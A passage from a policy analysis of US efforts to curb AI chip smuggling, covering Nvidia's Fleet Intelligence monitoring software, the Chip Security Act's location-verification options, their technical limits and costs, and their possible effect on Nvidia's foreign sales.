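The software also appeals to customers, especially foreign ones, because it creates no direct channel to the US government. The customer downloads the signed report and decides who gets it, whereas a law could let Commerce keep a register of chips and check their locations itself. But this arrangement gives less privacy than it seems to, because Nvidia holds the data on its own servers and is subject to American law. Commerce could ask for the data, as it did for Nvidia's records on Megaspeed.

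A customer who cares mainly about privacy might prefer a compulsory ping to Fleet Intelligence. The ping would reveal only a chip's rough location, while Fleet Intelligence also shows Nvidia how hard each chip is working, what software the server runs and which faults it has had.

### How the voluntary software compares with a mandate

The table compares Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia first offered it, with a ping that Commerce might require under the Chip Security Act.

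| | Fleet Intelligence as an option | A ping required by law |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to switch it on | The customer | Commerce, if it chooses pings over inspections and company attestations |
| Who sees the result | The customer, Nvidia and anyone the customer gives a report to | Whoever runs the check, which could be Commerce, and BIS if a company reports a failure |
| Whether the reading resists tampering | Well for a chip's identity on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but unclear for its location | Well, if the chip signs a timed reply |
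| What happens when a chip goes silent | The dashboard shows its server as offline | Under the committee's version, the seller investigates |
| Whether anyone must report it | No | Yes under the committee's version, but Commerce could drop the duty under the June text |

Technology accounts for little of the difference between Nvidia's voluntary software and mandatory location checks. Commerce could write a rule that exporters could satisfy with an improved version of Fleet Intelligence, and the software agent might hardly change. The law would mainly change what happens after a chip stops responding.

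A server that appears offline may have broken down, or the customer may have stopped the agent, disconnected it from the service or blocked it with a firewall. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page tells customers to check their firewalls if the agent can't get through, so this evidently happens to honest customers too. If a customer removes a machine from the inventory, reports can still list it with the date of removal, so an investigator could see, for example, that 200 servers in one data centre were removed on the same weekend.

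But someone has to review the location data. Nvidia could notice the pattern and ask the customer about it, and US export rules forbid a company from servicing goods it knows were exported illegally. The rules generally encourage but do not require companies to report violations to BIS, unless a licence says otherwise.

### A buyer who doesn't install the software

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur orders 64 servers, each with eight Blackwell GPUs, and intends to resell all 512 chips in China. It passes the seller's background checks, takes delivery at the address on its paperwork, and never downloads the agent.

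If a smuggling company refuses to install the software, its chips don't appear as offline on any dashboard, because the service covers only machines that customers have enrolled. The company can repack the servers and ship them to Shenzhen, where the new owner can install Nvidia's ordinary drivers and start work. Refusing the software deprives the smuggler only of free monitoring for chips it never meant to use.

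Nvidia could in principle compare the serial numbers it has sold with those in Fleet Intelligence and investigate any that are missing, but that doesn't help while most honest customers haven't installed the software either. For example, 10 of 1,000 buyers might be smugglers who won't install it. If a tenth of the 990 honest buyers install it, 901 buyers remain without it, and only about one in 90 of them is a smuggler. If a law required every buyer to install it and 980 of the honest ones complied, only 20 buyers would remain, few enough for BIS to visit, and half of them would be smugglers.

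The main weakness of a voluntary check is that a missing reply is informative only when the seller had reason to expect one. The check can still help an honest company prove that its chips are in the right place. A mandate would give sellers reason to expect a reply, even if it used the same software.

A more careful smuggler might install the agent, download a signed report showing all 512 chips in Malaysia, then disconnect the agent and ship the servers. The report would be genuine, as the inspection of the servers that reportedly ended up with DeepSeek may have been. A customer's bank or insurer might accept it without asking for another the following month. Under the committee's version of the bill, with regular pings, the next check would fail and the seller would have to find out why. A mandate that accepted inspections instead might still miss the scheme.

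### From a monitoring tool to an anti-smuggling tool

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", the specialist AI cloud companies, would have to enrol. This addresses part of the weakness, because a foreign neocloud that hasn't enrolled will stand out. Nvidia also said that customers could use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, so it now expects the government to see some of the results.

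There were earlier signs of this change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. Legitimate cloud companies value partner status, so requiring monitoring for it is a sensible way to get them to enrol. The requirement would put much less pressure on a front company that plans to buy once and disappear.

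Some sellers may adopt the software without pressure from Nvidia. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin (2026) that his company would gladly promise to use it if that helped get its sales approved (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS had just begun requiring licences for many exports to Malaysia. BIS could spread the software quickly without a new law by counting enrolment in an applicant's favour, although so far this is only a seller's hope.

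The November requirement still has large gaps. It applies to one type of customer, so a smuggler can avoid it by claiming to be another type. In the Tampa case, the buyer on paper was an estate agency. Nvidia also sells many chips to server makers, so it may depend on Dell or Super Micro to tell it who the final customer is. The paragraph announcing the requirement gives no start date and no penalty for a customer who enrols and later disconnects. Because the requirement is company policy, Nvidia can relax it at any time.

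Nvidia's only published figure for uptake, from the same announcement, is that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a number it says is growing. That is a respectable start for software that had been generally available for about six months, but it is fewer than the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia didn't say how many of the enrolled chips are outside the United States, which would better measure the software's value against smuggling. One of the two early users it has named, Lambda, is American.

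Three days later, Huang (2026) described Fleet Intelligence in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, as new technology that Nvidia had developed and deployed "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He didn't mention temperature, power use or failing parts, which had made up all of Nvidia's public pitch in December 2025 and most of it in May 2026.

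Huang's description is misleading about why Nvidia built the software. The official who spoke to Reuters said it was meant to let customers track their chips' performance, as large data centres commonly do. The description is more than relabelling, though, because Nvidia had added signed reports for audits and had demonstrated the location feature privately from early on.

The software can fairly be said to detect smuggling on machines whose owners leave it running, but the claim that it prevents smuggling is harder to defend. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that Nvidia can't switch off a chip that turns up in China. The data might still help Nvidia work out how the chip got there. Nvidia could then stop selling to whoever was responsible, which would prevent the next shipment.

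Huang also wrote that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". He promised to share information with the government and called for a partnership between government and industry. He didn't mention the Chip Security Act, or say whether Nvidia would accept a law requiring the kind of check it had just decided to impose on some of its customers.

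## Whether location verification works at scale and what it would cost

By late November 2026 Nvidia had built location software and decided to make some customers use it, so it could hardly argue that such software was impossible to build. Bill Foster, a congressman who has designed chips, says Nvidia representatives had told him privately that it was possible. It is much less clear whether location checks would work on huge numbers of chips, some of them owned by people trying to defeat the checks.

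### Foster's account of what Nvidia said

Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up in his discussions with Nvidia, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and hasn't confirmed the remark.

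This is one side's recollection, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But he knows enough about chips that he probably didn't misunderstand a technical conversation, and his account fits what others were reporting. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) reported that Nvidia had acknowledged it would be technically feasible to develop a system that sent "limited telemetry", including a chip's location. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that independent experts agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available.

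It isn't clear what "this" meant. The bill would allow inspections and company attestations as well as pings, and Foster also wants chips to need a licence to run. Even if Nvidia's representatives meant pings, an engineer can be sure of being able to build a ping system without believing it would stop a determined smuggler. Foster said he didn't ask why Nvidia wasn't already using such tools voluntarily. The answer might have shown whether the company doubted the tools worked or just didn't want to use them.

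In October 2026 the magazine asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. Nvidia replied that diversion was "insignificant" next to the computing power China already has, which bears on whether the checks are needed but not on whether they work.

### Which objections apply to which method

The July 2025 letter from the seven trade associations contains most of the industry's technical objections. Several apply only to pings, although the bill would also allow other methods.

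| Objection | Ping | Inspection | Company attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test at global scale | Applies | Applies, since BIS has no system of accredited auditors to share the work | Applies less, since large operators already count their equipment |
| Tens of millions of chips | Applies mainly to failed checks | Applies strongly | Applies weakly |
| Air-gapped data centres | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
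| Unreliable connections | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Deliberate deception | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Harm to performance or security | Applies | Applies slightly, since a stranger enters the building | Doesn't apply |

### The lack of a global test

The associations are right that published tests have been small. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the existing prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips rudimentary. Transformer reported that the demonstration used servers rented from Google's cloud as its landmarks. The demonstration showed that the method doesn't need specially built servers, but couldn't show how often it would fail across thousands of data centres.

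Fleet Intelligence, with 100,000 or more GPUs, is a much larger trial of one part of the problem. Customers can evidently install monitoring software on many machines without much trouble, but that doesn't show how often the software locates a chip correctly, or what happens when a customer tries to falsify the location.

The CAIS Action Fund calls the associations' demand a "Catch-22" because they oppose deployment and cite the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. The fund also calls further study a delaying tactic, which is too dismissive. A useful test could be fairly small. If 3,000 chips chosen at random from honest data centres all passed, engineers could be 95% confident that the check would wrongly fail fewer than about 0.1% of such chips.

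However, a larger sample of honest customers wouldn't show whether smugglers can cheat. To find out, Commerce would have to give skilled engineers some chips, perhaps a few dozen, and pay them to try.

CSET recommends testing after a law passes. Each responsible company would at first choose its own method, and BIS would later mandate whichever worked best or let companies keep choosing. The associations would get their trials in real data centres, but only after Congress had imposed the duty they want to avoid. The results would also be hard to compare unless BIS made every company report its failures in the same way.

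### Tens of millions of chips

The associations warned in their letter about tracking tens of millions of chips and AI servers around the world. Huizenga's June 2026 text would cover far fewer, since it exempts chips inside the United States and chips for uses outside data centres. But even the larger number wouldn't produce much traffic. If landmark servers pinged each of 30 million chips ten times a day, they would send about 3,500 pings a second in total, or about seven a second from each of 500 servers.

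Since at least 2004, network researchers have located computers by timing their replies to landmarks, which are servers at known locations. They have found that careful measurements can be slow. If every landmark pings the same computer at once, the traffic can also resemble an attack. An export check is easier because the verifier already knows where the chip should be and needs only a few nearby landmarks to confirm it.

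Failed checks would be a much bigger burden. If 0.5% of 30 million chips failed a monthly check, someone would have to explain 150,000 failures every month. Broken hardware would probably cause few of them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them in a year. At that rate, a fleet of 30 million would have only about 11,000 replacements a month. Most of the other failures would come from network faults, software problems or customers moving their machines. One fault could make every chip in a data centre fail its check, so an investigator might resolve thousands of failures with one phone call.

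Location checks also require a record of where each chip is supposed to be. BIS's licence and export records show how many chips have gone to a customer over time, not how many the customer has now. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although BIS already requires them from certain approved data centres, along with reports twice a year. Without an up-to-date inventory, an inspector who correctly counts 2,000 servers may not know that there should be 2,500.

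This problem gets worse when servers are resold. CSET wants a single body to know where every chip is meant to be and check that it is there, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted outside organisation. For ping-based checks, CSET would have an outside organisation certified by BIS run the landmark servers, because a chip designer has a conflict of interest when it checks its own customers.

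### Air-gapped sites and chips in transit

Inspections and company attestations answer most of the objection that pings can't reach air-gapped data centres. Foreign-owned air-gapped sites are harder to verify. Their owners might not qualify to sign attestations, so Commerce would probably have to send inspectors into buildings that the owners have worked hard to close to outsiders.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest another method that needs no connection. BIS would pick a chip at random by its serial number and ask the owner to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They rate this as highly effective. CSET disagrees. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that, of the methods CSET reviewed, only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, the four criteria it used. Mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software fell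 short on security. CSET has the better argument about mailed chips, since a chip could be flown from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours, well within a 48-hour deadline.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a system in which neighbouring machines regularly check that the others are still there. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid a gap in the checks. The system could work inside an air-gapped building, but someone would have to carry the results out. The checks would also show only that the machines were together, not where they were.

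Chips that are offline only some of the time are easier to check. A ping takes a fraction of a second, so a data centre that connects once a month could do a monthly check. However, a smuggler could blame poor connectivity for missed checks. Commerce could reduce this risk by requiring customers to declare an air gap before delivery and accept inspections from the start.

Chips in boxes can't respond to location checks either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the bill doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips, and shipping is one example. Avellar and Grunewald say a ping system can't detect diversion between export and installation. A deadline for the first response would help. If every chip had to respond within, say, 90 days of shipment, a server sent straight to Shenzhen would trigger an alert on day 91. An honest customer's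 server would also trigger one if the building for it wasn't finished, and such delays are common enough that the rule would need to allow extensions.

### Slow connections and rough locations

Network congestion matters less than the associations' letter implies, because a verifier can repeat the ping. If only one ping in ten returns quickly enough to be useful, 50 independent attempts give a 99.5% chance of at least one fast reply. Repetition doesn't help when the cable takes a long route, because that slows every reply. In that case, the verifier needs a landmark closer to the chip or on a more direct line.

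Mulligan reports earlier research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that a network aimed at smuggling routes could be smaller. That accuracy is only enough to identify a region. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A ping could show that a chip wasn't in Shenzhen, but it might not show whether the chip was in Singapore or across the strait in Johor, Malaysia.

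Verifying a chip's location to within 20 miles also requires a reply within about a third of a millisecond, by the fibre calculation. That limit includes the chip's processing time, so a chip that took five milliseconds to sign its answer would seem up to 500 km further away than it was. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by having the chip send a quick reply first and sign a record of the exchange afterwards, but they would have to build and test that on every generation of chip.

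Location checks are hardest near borders. In Hanoi, a reply has to arrive within about 1.3 milliseconds to be useful, so a data centre whose owner reported its location truthfully might still fail repeatedly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests satellite links for users near such borders. Owners would probably have to install antennas, and whoever ran the scheme would have to pay for satellite access. For a few sites near the Chinese border, sending an inspector seems simpler.

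### Deliberate deception

The associations complained that nobody had tested the technology against adversaries. This is their best technical objection, and it applies to every method in the bill.

An adversary can slow a chip's replies to location pings, which greatly enlarges the area where the chip could be. Mulligan notes that an area spanning much of the globe would itself look suspicious. But an honest customer with a very poor connection would look the same, so the ping gives investigators a lead rather than proof.

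Avellar and Grunewald warn that adversaries might also shorten the delay by using faster links, or take control of a landmark server. Faster links mainly threaten systems that estimate location from typical internet delays. A system that uses the speed of light in a vacuum as its limit can't be fooled this way, but its maximum distance is about 50% larger than one based on the speed of light in fibre. A compromised landmark is more serious because it could report any time the attacker chose. Using several landmarks under separate control would make this attack harder.

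The other danger is that someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses it elsewhere. James Petrie told Mulligan that Nvidia's key is very small and difficult to remove from the chip. An attacker would need highly specialised tools. But Tee and Happel (2026) say in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that adversaries with physical access could potentially extract the keys. Every chip has its own key, so a physical attack would have to be repeated on each chip. That might be worthwhile for an intelligence service but expensive for a smuggler with 10,000 chips. A software flaw that exposed the keys would be much worse, because an attacker could use it on every chip.

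Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small-scale tests, their proof of concept recognised previously fingerprinted GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. This is promising, but 100% was the best result, and small tests can easily miss rare mistakes. If one pair of chips in 10,000 were too similar to tell apart, a test on 30 chips would probably miss the problem because it includes only 435 pairs. In a fleet of a million, each chip would be indistinguishable from about 100 others on average.

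*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software timing checks as possible in the near term, but says that highly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research. A law passed in late 2026 could therefore lead fairly soon to a check that catches ordinary smugglers, but probably not to one that withstands the Chinese government.

If the allegations about dummy servers in the Super Micro case are true, inspections have already failed against less capable opponents. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of a site's representatives in advance, look for tampered labels and check that the equipment works. Asking a sample of chips for signed replies would be a stronger check still, but the inspection would then depend partly on the same secret keys as a ping.

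Video is cheaper but easier to fake. A company could show the auditor a computer-generated data centre, so Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors give unpredictable instructions during the call. Company attestations are technically the easiest to fake, because a dishonest firm can simply sign a false statement. The bill limits who may sign, which helps because a US court can reach an American company's assets and executives.

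A location check can be useful even if it can be beaten. A smuggler who now needs a warehouse and some stickers might instead need a hardware laboratory, and many would give up. CSET expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says the checks' serious shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

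### Performance and security

The associations also said that rushed security features could harm the performance and reliability of American chips. Occasional pings seem unlikely to slow a chip noticeably. Ten exchanges a day, each lasting 50 milliseconds, would take half a second in total, and the chip could continue its main work meanwhile. The CAIS Action Fund compares the process to temperature monitoring, which runs separately from AI training. The comparison is reasonable but isn't a measurement. Commerce could easily measure any slowdown by running the same training job with and without the software.

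Semiconductor Engineering reports that the right design depends on how precise the location has to be and how much power, performance and money the customer can spare. Enforcing the bill only requires finding chips in forbidden countries, so the Commerce Department has little reason to demand a very precise location every few seconds.

The objection that the extra code needed for a ping adds a security risk is harder to dismiss. Settling it would require a review of the code, which outside researchers could already start with the published part of Fleet Intelligence.

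### Time and engineering costs

Estimates of how long a ping system would take vary from months to years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while Avellar and Grunewald say about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but estimates it would take two to four years. Sceptics point out that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, but this doesn't apply if a firmware update is enough. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told Mulligan he didn't think it would be much work for Nvidia.

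The associations' letter warned of "steep costs" but gave no figure. The Congressional Budget Office's $12 million estimate covers only BIS's own administration.

IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up a software-based ping system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same report for a much higher total, with under $1 million for firmware alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Transformer breaks the server figure down into 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

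The low total apparently assumed only several dozen landmarks. Even then, 40 servers at $25,000 each would cost $1 million in a single year, so the higher estimate is safer. The firmware figure may also be too low, because a million dollars pays for only a few senior engineers for a year, and they would have to secure and test the update on several generations of chips. But even five times that amount would be trivial for a company of Nvidia's size.

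### An illustration of the cost per chip

This hypothetical example assumes one million covered chips abroad, of which 0.5% fail each monthly check. It also assumes that each failure takes an hour of staff time at $100, and that one failure in 100 leads to a $10,000 site visit.

| Item | Cost per year | Per chip per year |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, at $1 million spread over four years | $250,000 | $0.25 |
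| Landmark servers, at the high estimate | $12.5 million | $12.50 |
| BIS staff, at $12 million spread over five years | $2.4 million | $2.40 |
| Staff time on 60,000 failed checks | $6 million | $6.00 |
| Follow-up visits, 600 a year | $6 million | $6.00 |
| **Total** | **about $27 million** | **about $27** |

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. For a $25,000 chip, $27 a year is about 0.1% of the price. On these assumptions the cost is not "steep", although a small distributor might still struggle if the Commerce Department made it do the investigating.

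The total cost depends heavily on labour. If each failure took a full working day to investigate instead of an hour, the cost would rise to about $69 per chip. With ten million chips, the server cost would fall to $1.25 per chip, but there would be ten times as many failures to investigate, so the labour cost per chip would not fall. The best way for a company to lower the cost of a mandate would therefore be to reduce false alarms, which is a good argument for the trials that the associations wanted.

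Inspection costs depend on the number of visits rather than the number of chips. If the same million chips were in 2,000 data centres and a visit again cost $10,000, visiting each site once a year would cost $20 per chip, and quarterly visits would cost $80. The cost per chip would vary widely between sites. A visit would cost ten cents per chip at a 100,000-chip campus, where inspectors could examine only a sample in a day or two, and $156 per chip at a reseller with 64 chips. Small, little-known buyers like the reseller are among those BIS most needs to check.

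CSET compared the two methods much more systematically, simulating more than 10 million scenarios and modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Tavenner reports that pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This is strong evidence that pings are the better first check over a wide range of assumptions. It is weaker evidence about how many smuggled chips pings would find, because all the scenarios come from the same model and nobody has yet tried a ping system on real smugglers.

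CSET would still use inspections to follow up on suspicious results, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend much the same combination. A ping can cheaply narrow a million chips down to a few thousand that need explaining, but someone may then have to inspect those in person.

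## Whether a mandate would cost foreign sales

In the illustration above, location checks cost about $27 a year for a $25,000 chip. If a tracking law drove away 1% of foreign buyers, chipmakers would lose an average of $250 in revenue for every chip they would otherwise have sold abroad, about nine times the yearly cost of the checks. The industry's commercial case therefore depends on how customers would react.

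### How a tracking law might drive buyers away

The fullest version of the argument is *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, from March 2026. Mike Flynn of ITI wrote it, apparently for ITI's own website, and DQIndia, an Indian technology magazine, also ran it. Flynn expects a chain of events:

1. Congress requires companies to track exported AI chips.
2. Foreign buyers get the impression that the US government is tightening its control over American AI products, and start to doubt their security and privacy.
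3. Chinese companies advertise their own products as "tracking-free".
4. Some buyers choose the Chinese products, even though the American ones perform better.
5. American companies lose customers, and China gets closer to making its technology dominant around the world.

SIA warned that the bill could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. TechNet raised data sovereignty, the principle that a country should control data about its own people and systems. A government that holds this view might object to a register in Washington of every AI chip in its data centres. Jensen Huang has stressed the loss of influence, telling senators that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

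Flynn has some evidence that buyers act on distrust. He says some countries are replacing American software with open-source alternatives, and others have banned certain American products from government use. In April 2024, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein announced that it would move about 30,000 computers from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, which is free. But the announcement came a year before Cotton introduced his bill, so the distrust had other causes. Office software is also much easier to replace than AI chips. Most AI developers write their programs with Nvidia's CUDA software and would have to adapt and retest them for Huawei's chips.

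Flynn also points out that Chinese telecoms companies successfully sell highly sensitive systems to America's partners, but this example works against him. The US government has spent years warning those partners that Huawei's equipment might let Beijing spy on them, and many bought it anyway because it was cheap and worked well. If buyers cared that little about Chinese control of their phone networks, they may not care much more about an American server timing a chip's replies, especially when the American chip is the better product.

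For a mandate to drive foreign buyers to another supplier, that supplier must also have chips to sell. Switching to AMD wouldn't avoid tracking, because the law would cover its chips too. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that it could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would stay in China. Later that year, Transformer described Chinese suppliers as far behind in quality and scale, though China was reportedly trying to triple its production of AI chips in 2026. According to CSIS, Huawei's earlier supply allegedly included more than 2 million chips obtained from Taiwan's TSMC through front companies.

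Huawei's output has probably grown a good deal since then. But Beijing has been steering Chinese companies away from Nvidia, and the Huawei chips they buy instead leave fewer for export. Foreign buyers also take a legal risk by switching, since BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach US export controls. Flynn's argument will become stronger if Huawei catches up and makes more chips than Chinese buyers need.

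### China's summons of Nvidia

The industry's main evidence that a tracking law would frighten buyers comes from China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker AI chip designed for China to comply with US export rules. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, the regulator demanded documents and cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that the chips could be tracked and disabled remotely. It also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation, most fully in Reber's post, and CPO Magazine noted that nobody had published evidence for it.

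The Chip Security Act couldn't have put a backdoor in the H20, because Congress hadn't passed it and it would have applied only to chips exported later. It might not have covered the H20 at all, because Nvidia designed that chip to stay just below the performance limits in the export codes the bill lists. A bill requiring companies to add location checks suggests that the chips didn't already have them.

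Flynn's argument doesn't depend on the suspicion being reasonable, though, and the bill clearly helped spread it. Two weeks after the summons, *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms* (Durdu, 2025), a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, linked the bill to the alleged backdoors. A year later, Nvidia told investors that draft bills had already hurt its business. It said the proposals had led China's government to question the H20 publicly, and that this had discouraged customers from buying it.

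The lost sales were large. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company might sell as much as $5 billion of H20 chips in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, Fortune (2025) reported. The US government had begun granting licences for those sales. According to a summary by Game Industry Library (2025), Nvidia had made only about $50 million from them by its November filing, 1% of what Kress had thought possible in a single quarter.

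### What else could explain the lost sales

The bill was one of several possible causes. The White House's AI Action Plan, published eight days before the summons, also called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that month that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and wouldn't sell them even its third-best chips. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and moved to discourage H20 purchases partly because of them.

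Changing US export rules gave Chinese buyers a more practical reason to look for other suppliers. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could no longer sell and parts it had agreed to buy. In July the government reversed the decision. After that, a Chinese company planning a data centre would have wanted another supplier regardless of the Chip Security Act.

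Beijing's wish to build up its own chip industry probably mattered most. In the filing where it blamed draft bills, Nvidia also said that the Chinese government had restricted the licensed H20 sales and encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors. Sales figures don't distinguish a company that wants Nvidia's chips but can't get its government's approval from one that distrusts them for fear of being tracked.

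Sales of the next chip, the more powerful H200, support this explanation. From February 2026 the US government licensed small sales to particular Chinese customers, and Beijing restricted those too. The House committee dropped the strict location requirement in March, and Huizenga added his clause on kill switches in June. Neither change seems to have helped, since in August Nvidia still could not sell all the H200s it had licences for. If fear of the bill had been the main problem, the softer versions should have made at least some difference, although Beijing may not have trusted the new wording and the bill was still pending.

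Beijing also had other ways to put pressure on Nvidia. In September 2025, less than seven weeks after the summons, China's antitrust regulator preliminarily found that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by offering them degraded chips, as US export rules required. China has also endorsed energy-efficiency standards for data centres that Nvidia fears could exclude its chips. Without the Chip Security Act, Beijing would have lacked a convenient argument, but it probably would have discouraged the purchases anyway. The bill may have affected when Beijing did so and made the security allegation sound more plausible to ordinary buyers.

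### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia's accounts also suggest that much of the damage came before the summons. edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces the company's annual figures, shows revenue from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong of $12.3 billion in the year to January 2024, $25.0 billion the next year and $19.7 billion the year after. Subtracting Nvidia's published quarterly and half-year figures from the totals gives a more detailed picture:

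| Period | Revenue from customers headquartered in China | Share of all revenue | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | $9.7 billion | 22% | US requires H20 licences from April |
| May to July 2025 | $4.0 billion | 9% | Cotton introduces the bill in May; the summons comes four days after the quarter ends |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | $6.0 billion, or $3.0 billion a quarter | 5% | US licenses the H20; Beijing restricts purchases |
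| February to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | 6% | US licenses some H200 sales; Beijing restricts them |
| May to July 2026 | $7.9 billion | 8% | Restrictions continue |

Quarterly revenue fell by $5.7 billion before the Chinese regulator said anything about backdoors, and the April licence rule is the obvious explanation. After the regulator's summons, revenue fell by only another $1 billion a quarter. The second drop understates the effect of Beijing's opposition, because Nvidia might otherwise have recovered billions of dollars in H20 sales.

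By Huang's own estimates, Nvidia also lost much of its share of the Chinese AI chip market before the bill could have had any effect. In May 2025, about two weeks after Cotton introduced the bill, Huang said the share had dropped from 95% to 50% over four years. By October he said it was zero.

Little of the recovery to $7.9 billion in 2026 seems to have come from renewed shipments of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Nvidia says its shipments of Hopper data-centre chips to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue that quarter, or at most about $0.9 billion. Gaming and workstation products can't easily account for the other $7 billion, since the division that includes them brought in only $7.2 billion worldwide. Some of the rest was probably networking equipment, or data-centre products that Chinese-headquartered companies bought for use or resale elsewhere. Nvidia warns that goods may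 not go to the country where the customer is headquartered.

Few AI chip sales remain in China for a tracking law to damage. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The sales at risk are in other countries. Most of their governments have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to protect, so China is a poor guide to how they would behave.

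### Buyers outside China

Nvidia claims it is already losing customers elsewhere. In its August 2026 filing, it said that licensing requirements encourage customers in the Middle East and other regions to consider suppliers from China, Europe and Israel. It also said that export controls had led some foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from competitors. It named no governments and gave no value for the lost orders. Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to include every risk they can think of. The warning also concerns export controls in general, and customers who resent waiting months for a licence may not object to a location check.

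There is little sign in sales figures that talk of tracking has put governments off. Nvidia said on its May 2026 earnings call, transcribed by Moomoo, that "sovereign" revenue, from national AI projects, had risen more than 80% in a year, and that nearly 40 countries had its AI systems. These buyers should be among the most sensitive to American control, yet they kept buying for a year after Cotton introduced his bill, and after Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments. But they may have expected the bill to fail, or to exempt chips they already owned.

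The Gulf states offer a closer test because their buyers accepted actual conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies agreed, which shows that oversight by Washington doesn't always prevent a sale, at least when the buyer has a large order and no comparable alternative. A small company in Jakarta that needs 64 chips might find the same requirements too much trouble.

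Countries can be interested in Huawei for reasons other than a location-check mandate, as Malaysia's case suggests. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run on Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the announcement within days. The Chip Security Act had been introduced less than two weeks earlier, so it is unlikely to have prompted the plan. At the time, the US government was also replacing a Biden-era rule that would have limited how many advanced chips countries like Malaysia could buy. That limit was a much better reason to want a second supplier.

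Huawei is less likely to gain sales in India, where the government left it out of 5G trials in 2021 over security concerns. An Indian buyer who distrusted tracked Nvidia chips would probably have to buy other American chips covered by the same law or accept much less computing power. European governments worry more openly about dependence on American technology, as Schleswig-Holstein's decision illustrates. They may respond to a tracking law by subsidising European chip designers, but this would take years to affect Nvidia's sales.

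### How location checks could open markets

Supporters of a mandate predict instead that officials would approve more exports if they could check where the chips went. Cotton expressed this hope in his original bill, and the tracking companies made a similar claim about competitiveness in their letter.

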